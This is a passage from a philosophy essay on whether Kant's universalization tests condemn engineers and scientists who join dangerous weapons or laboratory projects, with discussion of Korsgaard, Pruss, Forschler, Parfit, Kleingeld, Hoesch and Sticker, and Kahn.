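One response is to allow more facts into the test. On Onora O'Neill's interpretation, as Kleingeld describes it, people who apply the test know that they are vulnerable and what normally happens when people act on the maxim. Kant's example seems to need at least this much, since creatures who never needed help could will a world without it.

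The critic can also point out that the engineer's own maxim describes the project as dangerous. It follows that everyone in the universalized world who can join dangerous projects does so, and we can see that such a world is dangerous without a forecast. We need a forecast only to estimate how dangerous it is, but the degree of danger may determine whether a rational agent could will it. The argument therefore depends on an estimate of risk, though Mill was wrong to say that it merely appeals to bad consequences.

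### The mismatch with wide duties

A maxim that fails only the contradiction in will test conflicts with a wide duty, which allows some latitude. That latitude suits the duty to help others, since a person who helps some of her neighbours may decline to help the rest. It seems wrong for technologies that could ruin everybody, because turning down four such projects does not entitle an engineer to join a fifth.

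Kleingeld faces the same difficulty with killing, because on her reading a maxim of killing can be conceived as a universal law but cannot be willed as one. She denies that it follows that killing violates only an imperfect (or wide) duty and so is sometimes permissible.

The mismatch is partly a misunderstanding, because the latitude applies to the positive duty, not to the failed maxim. Here that duty would presumably be to care about everyone's continued ability to live and pursue their ends. The engineer could serve this end by designing safety equipment or campaigning for a treaty, and Kant's principle would not specify how much of either she must do.

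This still does not explain why people may occasionally refuse help but may not occasionally join a dangerous project. One possible explanation, which goes beyond anything Kant says, is to universalize the occasional exception. If everyone sometimes declined to help, a person in trouble could usually find somebody else, so a rational agent could will that world. But if a hundred people could each start a dangerous project, and each started only one in a lifetime, the risk would still be 63%, which is too high for a rational agent to will.

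On this proposal, whether the duty is narrow depends on the size of the risk. If each project had only a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk from a hundred of them would be about 0.1%, and a rational agent might be able to accept that for a good enough purpose. A prohibition on endangering people has to depend on how dangerous the activity is, even though Kant would probably have disliked a strict duty that loosens as engineering improves.

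The proposal also leaves open whether anyone may enforce the duty. Korsgaard objects, in discussing murderous maxims, that failing this test leads only to duties nobody may enforce. The same objection applies here, because a government that bans a dangerous technology uses force against the people who would build it. A critic who wants such a ban needs a separate argument that these projects are unjust to the people they endanger.

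## What the tests require when others will not hold back

To apply Kant's tests, a person imagines a world where everyone acts on her maxim. But she has to choose in a world where some people will build the technology whatever she does. This gives the joiner a better defence than any considered so far, because she can say that the tests involve judging her by a world she cannot bring about.

Suppose that each of the ten projects carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, and that nine laboratories will go ahead regardless. The director of the tenth is then choosing between nine projects, which together carry a risk of 8.6%, and ten. If he asks what would happen if everyone built, he compares ten projects with none instead. Suppose also that by taking part he would discover a safeguard that cuts the risk of each rival project to 0.8%. The total risk would then fall to about 7.9%, even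 with his own project still at 1%, so staying out would leave everyone in more danger.

The safeguard has to be fairly good. His project adds about as much risk as one of the other nine, so he must cut each rival's risk by about a ninth just to make up for his own. If his entry makes the rivals hurry, he must cut their risk further. Many builders won't manage this, but it seems perverse to condemn one who would.

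### Two answers from Kant

Kant writes in the *Groundwork* that if everyone obeyed the moral law, they would form a kingdom of ends, a community whose members treat one another as persons with purposes of their own. He admits that someone who obeys cannot count on others to do the same, but he holds that the law "remains in full force, because it commands categorically" (4:438–439, in the translation used in Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie*, 1986).

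Kant seems to give the opposite answer in the *Doctrine of Right*, the half of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that deals with duties a state may enforce. He writes that when people live side by side without a common government, nobody has to refrain from encroaching on another's possessions unless the other gives equal assurance of holding back too (6:307). Nor does anyone have to wait to learn from bitter experience that a neighbour means him harm. People who fight in this condition do one another no wrong, because what holds for one holds for the other. But Kant adds that they do wrong in the highest degree by wishing to remain in it. They have a duty to leave it together and set up laws that protect everyone.

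These answers conflict less than they seem to. A law can hold without exception and still make a particular duty depend on what other people do, just as a promise stops binding someone when the other party releases him. In the *Groundwork*, Kant denies that morality lapses when others ignore it, but he does not claim that every maxim must disregard their conduct. In the *Doctrine of Right*, he makes the duty to leave other people's possessions alone depend on assurance, but not the duty to seek a condition in which everyone has that assurance.

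A laboratory director whose rivals have given him no assurance that they will hold back cannot use the argument about possessions to justify going ahead. Property involves mutual claims in a way that safety does not. A farmer who fences a field claims that everyone else must stay off it, and he can hardly claim this without agreeing to stay off their fields. If they won't agree, only he would be bound. But Kant thinks people have a right to freedom from birth, without first claiming anything, and they surely don't need to earn a right not to be killed. Besides, a farmer who lives downwind of the laboratory isn't building anything, so the director already has all the assurance he needs from him.

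So the lack of assurance that others will hold back may excuse the director to his rivals, but not to the people whom all the laboratories endanger. Kant also says that people who cannot avoid living alongside one another must leave the lawless condition. That requirement is easier to apply to the laboratories, because nobody can avoid living alongside the builders of a technology that could ruin everybody. A director who cites the lack of assurance as his reason for building must therefore want that assurance and act to get it.

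### Lying to the murderer at the door

Kant's best-known example of refusing to adjust to other people's wickedness is a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Kant held that one may not lie to him. He even held that if the victim has slipped out unnoticed, and the murderer leaves because of the lie and kills him in the street, the liar is responsible for the death.

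Korsgaard thinks the Formula of Universal Law permits this lie. On her practical reading, the question is whether lying could be everyone's method of keeping murderers from their victims. Lies usually work only because most people tell the truth, so most lies fail the test. But a murderer who goes around asking questions must suppose that people don't know he is a murderer. He would therefore expect an honest answer even if everyone lied to murderers, and the lie would still deceive him. Korsgaard concedes that the maxim "did not so much pass as evade universalization", because the murderer's own deception took away his protection.

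The lie does fail another of Kant's principles, the Formula of Humanity, which requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard takes this to mean that the other person must be able to assent to what one is doing, so he must know what is going on and have some power to stop it. Nobody can assent to being lied to, because a lie works only if the hearer doesn't know about it. The Formula of Humanity therefore forbids even the lie to the murderer.

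She explains the difference with a two-level theory modelled on Rawls, who separated the principles of a perfectly just society from the principles for dealing with injustice. The Formula of Humanity is an ideal to live up to in ordinary life. Where living up to it would make someone "a tool of evil", it becomes a goal to work towards instead. The Formula of Universal Law applies even then, so nobody may do what others in the same circumstances could not also do. She follows Kant's treatment of war. He did not expect a nation to let its enemies overrun it, but he wanted it to fight in a way that kept peace as its aim.

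Korsgaard developed this theory partly in response to the essay in which Williams told George's story. She agrees with him that a person needs a limited sphere of responsibility and must sometimes be able to say that he doesn't do that sort of thing. But she finds it grotesque for the householder to tell the truth and then deny responsibility for the result. She also rejects the common-sense rule that people may depart from their principles when the consequences would be "very bad", because it is hard to explain why slightly bad consequences wouldn't then be enough. On her theory, the ideal itself has to guide the departure, so George could not defend taking the job merely by showing that this would slightly reduce the total harm.

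### Pruss's criticism

Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, argues that the murderer would not be fooled. He knows he is a murderer, so if he also knows that everyone lies to murderers, he can work out that the householder will lie to him. Korsgaard's argument succeeds only if the law is to lie to people one *believes* to be murderers, since the murderer doesn't know what the householder believes.

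Pruss thinks that maxims do not normally contain this reference to belief. Someone who values learning from the wise has the maxim of learning from people who are wise, not from people she thinks are wise. Friends who wanted to help her follow it would correct her mistakes about who is wise.

Korsgaard partly anticipated this in a footnote. She points out that the householder only has to say whatever will conceal the truth, which won't always be the opposite of the truth. The murderer would then learn that he can't rely on anyone's answer, but not where the victim is. This is only a partial reply, because a murderer who believed the lie would go away, while one who distrusts every answer may search the house.

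The dispute matters to the virologist, whose maxim passes if everyone judges carefulness correctly but can fail if candidates only believe they are the most careful. If Pruss is right, the virologist should test the version that doesn't mention belief. If everyone acted on that version, nobody would take a post by mistake, because people would join only when their replacement really would be less careful.

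One of Pruss's own examples shows why this should not reassure the virologist. A drug cures one unpleasant disease but kills people who have another, and even well-trained doctors confuse the two. The maxim of prescribing the drug to patients one knows to have the first disease passes, but the maxim of prescribing it to patients one *thinks* one knows to have it fails, because many of them would die. Pruss concludes that belief does not belong in the maxim, since it is right to treat a patient whose disease one really knows. But a doctor writing a prescription can't tell by introspection whether she knows or only thinks she knows. The virologist likewise can't tell whether he knows or only thinks he knows that he is more cautious than others, so he has good reason to test both versions of his maxim.

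### Is joining like lying to the murderer?

Someone who joins a reckless project to restrain it is less like the householder than he might think, even if he too sees himself as departing from an ideal because other people are behaving badly.

Korsgaard permits the lie because the murderer is using the householder's honesty as a tool, and the householder may resist this. She says explicitly that this does not allow people to lie to others, or use force against them, just because their purposes are bad. A laboratory that openly advertises for a head of biosafety is not deceiving or forcing the virologist, so he has nothing of this kind to resist.

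The more serious difference is in who is affected. The householder deceives the murderer, who created the situation, whereas the virologist helps to run a laboratory that endangers neighbours who had no part in creating it. They may not know what the laboratory is making, and they have no power to stop it, so by Korsgaard's own standard they cannot assent to the danger. Korsgaard insists that a person must actually be in a position to choose, so it isn't enough that the neighbours might want him there if they knew about the other finalist.

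Korsgaard also gives two reasons why the householder ought to lie, and not merely may. The first is self-respect, since he should not let a murderer exploit his honesty. This seems to count against the virologist's joining. Nobody exploits him if he turns the post down, but if he accepts, the laboratory may use his good name to win permits and funding. The second is the duty to help people in need, which applies to the virologist too, because he might save lives by joining. But in Korsgaard's account, this duty gives someone a reason to lie only if the lie is already permissible. Likewise, it could favour joining but not make it permissible.

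Schindler is a closer parallel, because he deceived a regime that ruled by force, and Korsgaard allows people to resist force with lies. This gives him a defence that the logical reading seemed to deny him. Her account does not help someone who lies at a job interview to sabotage an ordinary missile firm. If a murderer announces his intention, Korsgaard thinks her argument does not apply, and the householder should refuse to answer unless the murderer forces him to. A firm that says openly that it makes missiles resembles this frank murderer, and the would-be saboteur can refuse to work there.

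### Forschler's maxims for an obedient world

Korsgaard relies on the Formula of Universal Law to set the minimum standard when other people behave badly. Forschler, in *From Supervenience to “Universal Law”*, argues that the formula is least reliable in exactly those conditions, because Kant confused two kinds of universality. Let *Mx* mean that person *x* follows a maxim, and let *W* mean that one can rationally will what comes after it:

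- Kant's formula: *W*(for all *x*, *Mx*), where *x* ranges over everyone in a single world.
- Supervenience: for all *x*, *W*(*Mx*), where *x* ranges over every possible person in every possible world.

Supervenience is the principle that if a reason justifies an action for one person, it justifies the same action for anyone in the same circumstances. Forschler thinks Kant was looking for this principle when he said that the moral law contains no limiting conditions. Kant instead asked about a world where everyone follows the maxim, which introduced a very unlikely limiting condition.

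Some bad maxims pass as a result. If everyone drove on the left, everyone would arrive safely, so the maxim of always driving on the left passes, even for someone in France, where people drive on the right. Absolute pacifism passes because a world of pacifists would be peaceful. Another of Forschler's examples is the maxim of giving exactly an equal share of the help people need, counting everyone who could contribute. If a village needs $1,000 for a well and a hundred people could contribute, each gives $10. But if only thirty of them do, the village has only $300 and can't build the well.

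Kantians have told Forschler that nobody actually follows such silly maxims. He replies that ordinary drivers improve on the formula by following local convention, and that the formula cannot explain why this is better when both maxims pass. That seems right, but his objection casts doubt only on maxims that pass Kant's test. If one can rationally will that anyone follow a maxim in any situation, one can also will that everyone in a single world follow it, so a maxim that fails Kant's test fails supervenience too. Forschler's argument therefore does not excuse the engineer who joins for pay and standing.

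Instead of Kant's question, Forschler would have a person ask how likely people are to achieve their rational ends if any number of others follow her maxim, and not only if all of them do. He imagines a man who rolls six dice every morning and, on days when they all come up six, kills someone if he can gain by it. The chance of six sixes is 1 in 46,656. Everyone could follow this maxim without making anybody's ends impossible, but in a city of a million people who followed it and always saw something to gain, there would be about 21 murders a day. Forschler compares this to the way people use new technologies that do diffuse or merely probable harm to billions. He admits that his revision may turn Kant's ethics into a form of consequentialism, which seems likely.

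The mitigating maxim passes easily, but the virologist can learn little from that about what will happen if he joins a real laboratory, where some candidates want the salary and some sincerely overrate their own caution. But his maxim differs from pacifism, which works only if everyone adopts it, because he does the most good where other people are careless and none where everyone is as careful as he is. If he is right about himself, he may do better on Forschler's test than on Kant's.

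### Parfit's licence for atrocity

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit raised a similar difficulty, which he called the ideal world objection. Podgorski's *Wouldn't it be Nice?* explains that Parfit used it against rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow whichever rules would have the best results if everyone followed them. The rule "never use violence" does very well by that standard, but in a world with violent people, it leaves the weak undefended.

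Parfit replies that an exception to pacifism for cases where someone else is violent first would pass the test whatever it permitted. One such rule is to be a pacifist unless someone else is violent first, and then to kill as many people as possible. If everyone followed this rule, nobody would be violent first, so the killing would never start. The results would be exactly as good as if everyone followed pure pacifism or a sensible rule of self-defence.

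Kantians face the ideal world objection too. Sarkar, in *Universal Law*, discusses it as one that Parfit also raised against Kant's formula. *Solving the ideal worlds problem* groups Kantians with rule consequentialists, because both derive what one person should do from a pattern in the behaviour of a whole group. The objection is particularly awkward for Korsgaard. She wants the Formula of Universal Law to tell people what they may never do in evil circumstances, but a maxim with Parfit's exception, which applies only in those circumstances, passes the formula's test.

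A version for builders would be, "I will build nothing unless a rival builds first, but then I will build as fast as I can and drop every precaution." If everyone followed this maxim, nobody would build first, and a rational agent could will that world. But once one rival starts building, the maxim permits the most dangerous kind of race.

The mitigating maxim has the same weakness to a lesser degree. If all the candidates are equally careful, the maxim never applies, so it would pass no matter what the virologist meant to do once he had the post. But universal adoption of the maxim does not make everyone equally careful, whereas universal pacifism guarantees that the exception never applies. If some candidates are less careful than others, people do take posts on the mitigating maxim, and the test covers what they do in those posts.

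A Kantian could repair the test by examining the exception separately. Suppose a rival has already started building, and everyone in that position drops every precaution. Given the risks, no rational agent could will this. The repair seems faithful to Kant, since a universalized world is one where everyone *in the relevant circumstances* acts on the maxim, and we can imagine that those circumstances have arisen. But it requires people to split their conditional maxims honestly.

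Parfit's solution was to favour rules that do best at every level of adherence, from nobody to everybody. Podgorski thinks such repairs don't address the real problem, which is that one person's choice cannot bring about most of these levels. He imagines, for example, one device that will bring endless happiness if everybody does a jumping jack at noon, and another that will destroy the universe if only some people do. Rule consequentialism in its simplest form requires a person to jump, even though most people have never heard of the rule to do so.

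If Podgorski's objection applies to Kant, it threatens both of his tests, since they too concern worlds that nobody can bring about alone. Kant has a partial defence, because he uses the imagined law to expose favouritism, not to forecast what an action will cause. But this defence only supports using the tests to reject maxims, so it doesn't show that the virologist may join just because his maxim passed.

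### Staying out if enough others do

The director could adopt a maxim that takes account of his rivals without using them as an excuse: "I will stay out if enough others do, and will work for an agreement meanwhile." Like the excuse, this maxim needs a purpose, presumably to prevent the harm the technology could cause.

The new maxim can lead to the same choices as the excuse, though at first it looks like the opposite. In the earlier example, any three of the ten engineers can build the missile. An engineer who sincerely follows the excuse joins if at least three of the other nine take part. Under the new maxim she stays out if enough others do, which here means at least seven, because that leaves only two others. At least three of the nine take part exactly when fewer than seven stay out. So if she joins whenever fewer than seven stay out, she always makes the same choice under either maxim.

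The two maxims differ in their purpose and in whether the engineer works for an agreement. An engineer who follows the excuse accepts what the others are doing, while one who follows the other maxim tries to get the group from ten to zero. She can't do that by leaving alone, because the missile needs only three people, but eight engineers could stop the project by leaving together. Each could sign a pledge to leave once seven others have signed, so nobody gives up her salary until the eighth signs. Two engineers who love missiles and refuse to sign could not prevent this, but three could.

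A pledge like this gives engineers the assurance that Kant's neighbours lack. If every engineer waits for the others to resign, nobody resigns. Pitt had the same worry about nations ending the slave trade. The pledge also makes going first much safer, because the first person to sign risks only her employer's displeasure.

The maxim easily passes both tests. If everyone adopted it, everyone would be working for an agreement, and only distrust or a dispute about terms could keep them from reaching one. A rational agent can will such a world. Parfit's example also raises the question of what the maxim allows when other people refuse. Strictly, it does not give the engineer permission to join, because she has said only that she will stay out if enough others do. If her colleagues refuse to sign and she takes the job, she needs a further maxim, and if her purpose is pay and standing, that maxim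 is the indifferent one again.

People can also abuse the word "enough". A director who will stop only when every rival has stopped, with perfect proof, has promised very little. How many rivals must stop should depend on why he is building. If he builds because careless rivals threaten everyone, enough of them have stopped once his project would no longer reduce the threat from those that remain. He could also easily fake working for an agreement, for example by giving a speech once a year. Better evidence is whether he would accept terms that put him at a disadvantage, such as inspections or the loss of his lead. The same questions apply to AI companies that offer to pause if their rivals pause.

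### What it requires of someone who has already joined

An engineer already at the missile firm can adopt this maxim too. She is in some ways better placed to act on it than an outsider such as a sympathetic teacher, because her signature on the pledge counts towards the eight and the teacher's does not.

A researcher who joins because others will not hold back has to be ready to leave when enough others are, even if the work is going well and she has just been promoted. Rotblat set a good example by leaving the bomb project when his reason for joining disappeared, although he acted alone. She should also tell her colleagues what would make her stop, because a condition they don't know about can't reassure them. A director has to tell rival laboratories what would make him stop and let them check that he is keeping his word. Otherwise he can't complain that they give him no assurance.

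Kant's rules for war suggest a limit on how she and the director may compete in the meantime. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he forbids a state at war to use assassins, poisoners and other means that would make mutual trust impossible in a future peace. A laboratory that hides a dangerous project from its rivals, or breaks a promise to let inspectors in, similarly damages the trust that a future agreement would need. An employee who believes in such an agreement should refuse to help with either, even if she thinks the rivals are doing the same.

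The firm may forbid her to organize a pledge or even to speak about an agreement. She could look for quieter ways to work toward one, but if there are none, she cannot stay and keep to this maxim. The maxim by itself also doesn't give her a reason to stay while she waits. She needs a separate reason, such as the virologist's, and she has to keep checking that it is still true.

Korsgaard thinks that people who depart from an ideal for good reason should still regret it, so the engineer should worry if the work stops bothering her. It is harder to say how long she may keep working while she waits for an agreement. Suppose that after ten years an agreement is no closer, and her designs have made the missiles far more accurate. She may have been sincere, but the firm has had ten years of her best work, and it can point to her scruples whenever anyone calls it reckless.

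## Does a failed maxim condemn the work or only the reason for it?

An engineer who spends ten years at the missile firm waiting for an agreement may produce the same designs as a colleague who never worries about the danger. Kant's tests apply to maxims, so they could condemn one engineer and clear the other. It is less clear what that would imply about the designs.

Four engineers write the same kind of code for the same guidance system, and they are equally good at it:

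- Petra works for pay and standing, and tells her friends that the firm would finish the missile without her. She acts on the indifferent maxim.
- Ruth took her post because she believed the next applicant on the firm's list was careless. She acts on the mitigating maxim.
- Walter wants his country to have the missile before a less careful rival does. He acts on the racing maxim.
- Simon thinks the missile is safe, because nobody will dare to start a war once it threatens the enemy's capital. His maxim is "To help keep the peace, I will do defence work that makes war less likely."

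Simon sincerely believes the missile is less dangerous than the other three think, but they are right. Petra's maxim fails the contradiction in will test if it would be dangerous enough for everyone to join. Ruth's passes if candidates judge one another's caution correctly, and Walter's is doubtful if racing makes everyone's technology less safe. Simon's passes easily, because the world would be safer if the only defence work people did was work that makes war less likely.

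Ruth restrains the project even while her code is indistinguishable from Petra's. She keeps the careless applicant out, and she will refuse if a manager ever asks her to skip a safety test, whereas Petra would skip it for a bonus.

In Olson's logic, an action is judged together with its purpose, and a maxim is impermissible unless someone can prove it permissible. Even with this cautious default, a verdict against writing guidance code for pay leaves open whether someone may write it for another purpose.

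So if Petra's maxim fails, she may not go on acting on it, and her excuse does not justify her. It doesn't follow that Ruth should stop or that the firm should scrap the missile. Petra may not even have to resign, since she might come to have a better reason for staying. But claiming a better reason isn't enough to have one. If she would keep her job even when a more careful engineer wanted it, she is still there for the salary.

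One maxim can also lead to many actions. Petra's interest in pay might lead her to repair the missile's self-destruct mechanism if the customer offers a bonus for it. It would be strange to conclude that she should leave it broken.

### Parfit's egoist

Parfit uses cases like this against Kant's formula in his Mixed Maxims Objection. He imagines an egoist who always acts on the maxim "Do whatever would be best for me." The egoist pays his debts to protect his reputation, and he saves a drowning child hoping for a reward. The egoist could not rationally will that everyone be an egoist, so his maxim fails. If every act on a failed maxim were wrong, he would act wrongly whenever he paid a debt, which is absurd. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, grants that such acts have no moral worth but denies that they are "contrary to duty".

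A Kantian could answer that what the egoist does is permissible, but that he acts wrongly in doing it. Parfit thought this answer failed too. The egoist acts on the same maxim when he puts on warmer clothes, and Parfit saw no sense in which he then acts wrongly. He said the same of a man who jumps into a river to save a child, hoping for a reward, when the rescue is so dangerous that nobody has a duty to attempt it.

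Parfit concluded that Kantians should test descriptions of acts that include everything morally relevant, rather than policies. On his revised formula, an act is wrong unless it is permitted by some principle that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. "Everyone" includes the people within range of the missile. The four engineers would probably all get the same verdict, since they do the same thing in the same circumstances.

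Hoesch and Sticker (2021), in *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, think this concedes too much. They imagine that the egoist is taking medicine for a cold when he is told that a dying person needs all that is left. On his maxim, he would take it anyway. Even if no dying person exists, he is already prepared to let one die, and they regard this as a fault in how he acts now. The man at the river would also have thrown the child in if he had expected a reward for it. They also cite Barbara Herman's example of a reformed gangster, who feels remorse for the person he was and for what he could easily have done.

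This seems right about Petra, who has not yet skipped a safety test but would for money. It is less convincing about the warm clothes, because it is more natural to say that a bad man is putting on a coat than that he acts wrongly by putting it on.

Hoesch and Sticker add that the man at the river need not give up his maxim entirely, since he might then leave the child to drown. He can seek rewards as long as he does not violate anyone's rights. Petra could similarly decide to earn a good salary only as long as her work endangers people less than her replacement's would. She would then have to leave if a more careful engineer wanted her job.

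### Could someone do the same work for a good reason?

Hoesch and Sticker think a more serious version of the objection is that if the same maxim can lead to both good and bad actions, testing maxims may not tell us which actions are permissible. Onora O'Neill has suggested that Kant cared mainly about maxims and only secondarily about actions. Hoesch and Sticker reply that Kant often judged actions too, and that when someone is drowning, what matters most is that somebody pulls him out.

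Their solution, which develops a proposal by Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm, is that an action is permissible if and only if someone could do it on at least one permissible maxim. An honest person in the egoist's position could pay the debt for a good reason, so paying it is permissible even though the egoist's own maxim fails.

Parfit objected that clever people could always find a maxim that passes. A thief could adopt the maxim of stealing from women dressed in white who are eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. He could will that everyone act on it, because the situation will hardly ever arise again. Hoesch and Sticker therefore require a permissible maxim to mention only morally relevant properties, meaning those that affect what people have reason to will, which rules out details like the strawberries. But a maxim need not mention every relevant property,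 so it can still be a general policy.

Hoesch and Sticker argue that a maxim can still fail when it omits an important fact. For example, someone pointing a gun at another person could adopt the maxim of moving his finger whenever he is in the mood. They say this maxim fails because it is so general that it would let anyone shoot him on a whim, and nobody could will such a world. Similarly, Petra can't escape by describing her work as writing whatever code her employer wants, because that maxim also covers code that disables the brakes in her car.

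### Kahn on particular acts

In *Maxim Tokens and Maxim Types* (2024), Samuel Kahn notes that, strictly speaking, actions rather than maxims are permissible or impermissible, and that an action's status depends on the maxim the person acts on. This suggests that the egoist acts impermissibly when he pays his debt, as Parfit feared. The result is less absurd if it applies only to this man's payment on this occasion. Philosophers call a particular act a token and the kind of act a type. Petra's coding today and Ruth's are two tokens of the same type, so one can be wrong and the other permissible.

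Kahn makes the same distinction for maxims. In his example, Kat makes a lying promise to get rent money, reforms, and years later makes another. Mat, on the other side of the world, makes one to keep his car. Together they have adopted three tokens of one type of maxim. Kahn thinks Kant's principle applies to the tokens, so each needs its own argument.

Kahn bases this on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which he thinks Kant applied to the particular act at the moment of acting. A woman who could normally run to save a drowning child has no duty to if she gave blood that morning and would faint on the way. Kahn argues that her temporary inability could not matter if the type of maxim settled every case. But a maxim can include the agent's abilities among its circumstances, so his argument doesn't clearly rule out testing types of maxim.

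If Kahn is right, a verdict against Petra creates only a presumption against the next engineer who works for pay. That engineer can rarely rebut it by claiming to be unable to do otherwise. Kant thought that even a man threatened with death could do his duty, and Petra risks only her salary. Testing only types of action has a different difficulty, which Dunn (2026) raises in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*: a theory limited to kinds of action may be unable to guide what people do.

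Many engineers will have more than one reason for their work. Petra might want the money and also hope to keep a careless applicant out. Kahn finds it unclear how to judge an act done on two maxims if only one passes, and suggests treating them as a single combined maxim. He also considers people who adopt one maxim on the basis of another. An engineer might, for example, decide to restrain dangerous projects because firms pay well for it. Kahn suggests that the more specific maxim determines whether her act is permissible, so her work could be permissible even though she adopted that maxim for a bad reason.

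### Does a failed maxim create a duty?

In *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant’s Universalizability Tests*, Kahn also argues that the universalization formulas can only rule maxims out, not establish which ones people must adopt. Kant tells people to act *only* on maxims that pass, not on every maxim that does. If every passing maxim were obligatory, someone with a thermostat might have a duty to try all 31 settings from 55 to 85 degrees.

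Kahn argues in *The Problem with Using a Maxim Permissibility Test to Derive Obligations* that a maxim's failure does not make its opposite obligatory. Herman holds that since people may not adopt the maxim of never helping anyone, they must adopt the maxim of sometimes helping some people. Kahn replies that a person might adopt neither. Nobody at any time may adopt the maxim of driving into pedestrians, but it would be absurd to say that Neanderthals had a duty to adopt a maxim about cars. People can comply with a prohibition on a maxim without adopting another one, as they do when they are asleep.

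Considering only people who are deliberating about the matter does not help either. Someone deciding whether to volunteer at a soup kitchen could resolve to help on weekends, when the staff is short, or when a friend can come too. Kahn argues that since more than one of these maxims is permissible, none is obligatory.

Petra could, for example, make medical scanners, or keep her job on the condition that she leaves if a more careful engineer wants it. The failure of her present maxim does not oblige her to choose either option or to campaign for a treaty, so a critic who wants to derive a wide duty to protect others needs a further argument.

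Kahn's doubt is less of a problem for a critic who only wants to show that nobody may write the guidance code. It would be enough to show that none of Petra's permissible options includes writing the code, without showing that she must adopt some particular maxim instead.

### What it would take to condemn the work

Let *A* be the work of writing the guidance code. The failure of Petra's maxim establishes only the first of these claims, while condemning *A* requires the second:

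- At least one maxim on which a person could do *A* fails.
- Every maxim on which a person could do *A* fails.

The critic needs the second claim as an extra premise. Together with Hoesch and Sticker's account of permissible actions, it implies that the work is wrong whoever does it. But the claim is hard to establish, because a single maxim that passes the tests would refute it.

Simon seems to refute it, since he does the work on a maxim that passes. But if a sincere mistake were enough to make the work permissible, hardly any work would be wrong, because someone could always be misled about it. A nurse who injects poison from a mislabelled bottle may be acting on the maxim of giving patients their medicine, but that doesn't make it permissible to inject poison.

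Hoesch and Sticker's condition refers to the morally relevant properties of the situation and the action. Making war less likely is not a property of Simon's work, even though he thinks it is. The critic should therefore count only maxims on which a person could do the work without being mistaken about the relevant facts. This restriction departs somewhat from Kant, who allowed a person's maxim to reflect his ignorance, but it lets the critic reject Simon's maxim as a defence of the work without accusing Simon of bad faith.

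Ruth's maxim is harder to reject. If the next applicant really is careless, she can act on it without being mistaken, so the extra premise is false. Petra's work is then permissible too, if the same applicant would replace her. If the next applicant is just as careful, Ruth's maxim no longer applies, and the premise might be true. The critic would still have to rule out other good reasons for the work, such as defending a country from an invasion.

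Purely protective work also poses a problem for the critic. Suppose a fifth engineer designs a lock that prevents anyone from launching the missile without two officers' keys. Her maxim is "To prevent accidental launches, I will build locks for missiles that will be in service anyway." If everyone able to build such locks acted on it, there would be fewer accidents, and a rational agent could will that. The word "anyway" doesn't make the maxim fail, because her purpose is to make those missiles safer.

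So the extra premise is false if it covers all work on the project. A critic has to defend it separately for each kind of work, such as guidance code or locks. Even building a lock may help deployment, if the army refuses to put the missile into service without one. The engineer's maxim then doesn't apply, because the missile would not be in service without her lock.

### People who never consented

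Farmers who live near the missile base have not agreed to the danger, whatever the engineers' reasons are. This suggests that Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids using people merely as a means, might condemn the work directly. Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends and act on rational principles. The formula allows some uses of other people, as in Kant's example of a customer who uses a mason to build a house while the mason uses the customer to earn money.

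Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, explains the difference in terms of consent. A person uses someone merely as a means if she uses him for her own ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his genuine consent to being used that way. It isn't enough that he happens to consent, so the dictator who experiments on people would still be using them merely as means if she chose only willing victims because she found that funny.

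This prohibition applies only when one person uses another. Kleingeld points out that someone who lets a stranger drown does wrong but does not use the stranger. Similarly, Petra endangers the farmers without using them, since she would earn the same salary if they moved away.

Simon expects the missile to keep the peace by threatening the people of the enemy's capital, so they serve his purpose, and he has not made this conditional on their consent. Kleingeld judges whether someone is using others by that person's own reasoning. On her account, Simon therefore seems to use these people merely as means, while Petra, who thinks only of her salary, does not. If so, the formula does not condemn all four engineers alike.

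The formula also requires people to treat humanity as an end, and Kleingeld thinks someone who lets a stranger drown out of indifference violates this requirement. Petra might violate it by ignoring the farmers. But *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* objects that on Kleingeld's reading this requirement should also apply only to people we use, and suggests rewording the formula to change its scope. Without a change like this, the formula may not protect the farmers.

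Even when someone uses others merely as means, the outward action may be permissible. Kleingeld imagines a man who roams parks looking for unconscious joggers to resuscitate, only because he wants to become famous. He uses a jogger merely as a means when he revives her, but reviving her is permissible. Kleingeld compares him to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the normal price out of self-interest. On her reading, then, the Formula of Humanity can also condemn a person's reasoning without condemning the work.

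Korsgaard's standard, that other people must be able to assent to the action, comes closer to a test of the work itself, since the farmers have no power to stop the missile. Kleingeld objects that this standard permits too much. An extreme altruist could agree to be killed for his organs, so the standard would not count a surgeon who kills a healthy person for them as using that person merely as a means. The standard may also forbid too much, since people who live near a planned dam often have no power to stop it either.

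*Never Merely as a Means* argues that consent matters only when acting without it would violate a duty that depends on consent. To condemn the guidance work on this view, a critic has to show that the engineers owe the farmers a duty not to put their lives in grave danger without their consent. They plausibly do, and this duty could count against the work itself, because it would apply to all four engineers whatever their reasons. But the critic would then be condemning the work for violating this duty, and would no longer need to show that Petra's maxim fails.

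### Three verdicts on the engineers

When people criticize someone for taking a dangerous job, they may mean that the work is wrong, that the person acts wrongly in doing it, or that the justification fails. These verdicts can come apart. Suppose that the next applicant for each post really is careless, that racing makes the missile less safe, and that Simon has checked the evidence as well as anyone could expect. Leaving aside any separate duty to the farmers or the people of the capital, Hoesch and Sticker's approach gives these results:

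| Engineer | Does the justification succeed? | Does the engineer act wrongly? | Is the work itself wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | No | Yes | No |
| Ruth | Yes | No | No |
| Walter | No | Yes | No |
| Simon | No, because he is mistaken about the danger | No | No |

The last column is the same for everyone because Ruth's maxim would give any of them a good reason to do the work. If the next applicant were just as careful, and there were no other good reason for the work, all four answers in that column would change to "yes". Ruth's justification would also fail, because she would not be keeping anyone careless out. But if she had good evidence that the applicant was careless, she would be like Simon, who does something wrong without acting on a bad principle.

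A justification can also fail when the person's real reason is a good one. Ruth might get tired of explaining herself and tell her brother that someone else would do the work anyway. That justification is no better than when Petra gave it, but it isn't the reason Ruth is acting on.

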